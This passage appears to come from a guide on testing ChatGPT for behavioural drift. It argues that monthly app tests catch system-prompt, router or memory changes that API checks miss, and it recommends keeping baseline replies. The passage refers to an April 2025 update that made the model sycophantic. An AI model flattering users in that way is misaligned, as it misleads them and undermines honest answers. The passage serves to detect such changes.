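The monthly app test is necessary because OpenAI can change the system prompt, the router or memory without changing the model behind the alias. The daily API checks might miss all of these changes.

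OpenAI published its release note on April 25, 2025, so a team that tested that day would have reached the faulty model before the prompt patch. A team that tested only on a weekly schedule would probably have missed it.

All of this requires a baseline from before the update, which testers can't collect after OpenAI has replaced the model behind chat-latest. A team that may want to measure the next change should collect its first round of replies now and keep them in full, so that it can regrade them if it later finds a better measure of sycophancy.
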